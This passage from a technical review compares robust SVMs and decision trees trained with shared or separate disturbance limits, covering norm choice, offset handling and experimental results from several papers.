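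A radius can also be measured in the wrong norm. If each of 100 features can be off by 0.1, the total disturbance can have a Euclidean length of 1, so a Euclidean radius of 0.1 covers only a tenth of it. Using the wrong norm also affects the error count. For w = (3, 4) and a margin score of 2, the distance to the boundary is 0.40 in the Euclidean norm, 0.29 in the largest-coordinate norm and 0.50 in the sum norm. A disturbance limit of 0.35 can therefore cause an error only if it is measured in the largest-coordinate norm.

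Some programs treat the offset b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Nguyen and colleagues do this and say it loses no generality, but in a robust SVM it changes the problem, because the formula then allows errors in the constant feature, and ρ‖w‖ becomes ρ√(‖w‖² + b²). If we add 100 to every x in the five-point example, the classifier with w = 5/7 needs b ≈ −71.3 to make the same predictions. The protection term becomes about 100 times as large, although the errors have not changed. Keeping b out of the norm avoids this, while centering the features only reduces it.

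Setting every limit to zero is a useful check on the program, since the result should match the nonrobust version of the same model. In the kernel method of Piazza and colleagues, for example, a zero radius in the measurements gives a zero radius in the kernel's space.

Testing only with the disturbance assumed in training hides errors in that assumption. For example, neural networks trained against a separate limit on each image lost much of their accuracy when an attacker could divide a total amount of disturbance among the images. A better test includes disturbances with separate limits, disturbances with a shared limit, random noise, and any instrument drift that could affect all the points together, each at several sizes.

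### Experiments with linear and kernel classifiers

In the broadest comparison, Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues tested robust versions of SVMs, logistic regression and decision trees on 75 public data sets. Adding robustness to the unregularized methods improved accuracy on most data sets. The gains were largest on difficult problems with many features, where accuracy on new data rose by an average of 5.3% for SVMs, 4.0% for logistic regression and 1.3% for trees.

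These averages describe the favorable cases, and the baseline had no penalty. An ordinary norm penalty itself protects against a shared disturbance, so it might have produced much of the same gain. Bertsimas and colleagues also report an advantage over regularized methods in experiments with synthetic data.

Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2021), in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Support Vector Machine*, put a hyperrectangle or an ellipsoid around each observation and tested the classifiers on real data. The robust versions helped most on data sets with few observations. This fits Wasserstein radius theory, in which the allowance for sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. Maggioni and Spinelli extended the approach to curved boundaries and report benefits over several other kinds of SVM on real data.

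An ordinary SVM implicitly has a shared limit of ‖w*‖/C on the total disturbance, so comparing it with a robust SVM that has separate limits also compares the two kinds of limit. But the comparison gives little evidence about which kind is better unless both allow the same total disturbance.

This limits the earlier evidence that an ordinary SVM often does better under neutral noise than a classifier with separate limits on each point. Xu and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Trafalis and Gilbert for this result but give no accuracies, radii or penalties, so readers can't tell from their account whether the totals matched.

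*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) tests a robust SVM that puts a separate uncertainty set around each point, designed for measurements that must be positive. The SVM has no penalty on w, which avoids counting protection twice. On the Wine Quality data set, enlarging the sets changed the optimal value and the test accuracy in much the same way as lowering C in an ordinary SVM.

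The formula for norm limits suggests why. As long as n, the number of points with worst-case losses above zero, changes little, separate limits of ρ act like an ordinary penalty with c close to nρ. The experiment therefore supports the link between robustness and regularization, but curves of the same shape don't show that the two methods protect equally well against a given disturbance.

### Trees trained with a shared budget

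Justin and colleagues trained decision trees to make as few mistakes as possible when all records share one budget for changes. Their features are integers or categories, such as survey answers, and each unit of change uses some of the budget. If q is the probability that an entry is correct, changing an unbounded integer by one uses log(1/(1 − q)). The total budget for m records is −m log λ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and a lower λ gives more protection.

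For q = 0.8 and λ = 0.85, the method allows 1,000 records to change by at most 100 units in total, but with four integer features per record, the expected total change under the same noise model is 1,000 units. The limit is so low because the method excludes any change that is much less likely than no change at all. Typical noise therefore falls outside the uncertainty set, and the worst-case guarantee does not apply to it.

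The robust trees were still more accurate on noisy data than a regularized tree with no robustness. Justin and colleagues tested 12 public data sets, four tree depths, four average levels of certainty and seven budgets, and generated 5,000 noisy versions of the test data for each combination. The robust trees improved average accuracy by up to 4.85% and "worst-case" accuracy by up to 12.48%. "Worst-case" here means the lowest accuracy in the 5,000 random draws, and an adversary could probably lower it further.

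This is a stricter comparison than one with unregularized trees, because the strength of the baseline's penalty was tuned on a validation set. However, that set contained no added noise, so the penalty could not be tuned to the disturbance. Each data set was also split randomly into training and test data only once.

The size of the budget mattered more than an accurate noise model. Gains were similar when the test noise differed moderately from the noise assumed in training. Values of λ between 0.75 and 0.9 worked best. In the example with 1,000 records, these values allow between 65 and 178 units of change. Within this range, the robust trees lost 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average on test data without noise, so a user who expects little or no disturbance would be better off with the ordinary tree.

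Trees trained with larger budgets had fewer splits. The median number was four for λ of 0.95 or more, two for λ = 0.85, and zero for λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.5, then, at least half of the trees gave every record the same label, as a linear classifier with w = 0 does. Larger budgets also made training harder. At λ = 0.5, 72 of 192 runs ended with a gap of more than 50% between the solver's best tree and its bound on the optimum, compared with none when there was no disturbance.

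### Comparisons at equal total disturbance

Justin and colleagues also compared their trees, which use a shared budget, with those of Bertsimas and colleagues, which limit each record separately. They set the separate limits to add up to roughly the shared budget. On two data sets with only yes-or-no features, the trees with a shared budget did better by up to about 15% on average in the worst of the random draws.

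This result is weak evidence about how the two kinds of limit compare, because the methods also use different definitions of robustness. Bertsimas and colleagues require every record to keep the same prediction under all allowed changes, even if the prediction is wrong. In a nine-point example with identical separate limits, that rule leads to a tree with three mistakes, while counting worst-case mistakes directly leads to a tree with two mistakes.

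The matched limits also suit yes-or-no features poorly. For q = 0.8 and λ = 0.85, each record's answers can change by a total of 0.12. But an answer coded as 0 or 1 cannot change by 0.12, and such a change would not move it across a threshold of 0.5 anyway. The separate limits should then have no effect, while the shared budget can still flip answers in some records.

Yet the trees with separate limits lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy on undisturbed data at every budget, even at λ = 0.99, where the limit in this example is below 0.01. Protecting against such a small change cannot explain such a large loss. The optimization is a likelier cause, because the solver left much larger optimality gaps for these trees when it ran out of time.

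*Towards Robust Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and Merten, 2024) offers a cleaner comparison, although its trees choose routes instead of class labels. Each tree picks a path through a network based on the observed travel costs. The adversary can change these costs but not the true ones.

In a small example, a tree trained without protection chooses paths with a total cost of 36 over five records. An adversary with a shared budget of 5 can raise this to 50 by changing one record. If the adversary could change every record by up to 5, the cost would reach 64. Separate limits of 1 per record allow the same total change as the shared budget, but the cost stays at 36 because no single record can change enough to alter the choice of path. Another tree also has a cost of 36 on the undisturbed data but only 41 under the shared budget, so in this example protection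 does not raise the cost when the data are undisturbed.

The larger experiments used artificial road grids, with shared budgets equal to the sum of the separate limits. Goerigk and colleagues first generated random trees and measured each one's worst cost under both limits. The two costs were strongly correlated. They then trained trees for each limit. Trees performed best when trained with the limit used in the test, but training with the other limit was still almost always better than ignoring disturbance.

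The next table shows the cost on undisturbed data relative to a tree trained without protection, for four-by-four grids. Negative numbers mean lower costs, and each figure is an average over 20 problems.

| Training records | Shared, training data | Separate, training data | Shared, new data | Separate, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.75% | 0.00% | −2.03% | −2.20% |
| 5 | +1.25% | 0.00% | −1.78% | −2.21% |
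| 7 | +2.05% | +0.08% | +0.36% | −2.00% |
| 10 | +2.04% | +0.24% | −0.93% | −3.28% |

Protection usually lowered the loss on new data even without disturbance, much as a penalty reduces overfitting. Separate limits gave a lower loss on new data than the shared limit in six of the seven problem sizes tested, including the four in the table. This agrees with the earlier comparison of the sets, in which the shared limit was more cautious when the totals were equal.

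### The missing experiment for linear classifiers

Neither the 2008 version nor the 2009 journal version of Xu and colleagues' paper reports experiments. A simple experiment could test their criticism of separate limits. For a total disturbance c and m training points, one would train an SVM with the penalty c‖w‖∗ and a second classifier with separate limits of c/m and no penalty. One would then test both on held-out data disturbed under a shared limit, under separate limits and by random noise, at several values of c.

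On non-separable data, the two objectives differ only when some points lie beyond the margin, and even then the predictions can agree. For example, on the five points with a total limit of 1, the SVM has w = 5/7 and separate limits give w = 5/6, but both put the threshold at −0.2. An informative experiment therefore needs many data sets in which a large share of the points lie well beyond the margin and the two methods choose different boundaries.
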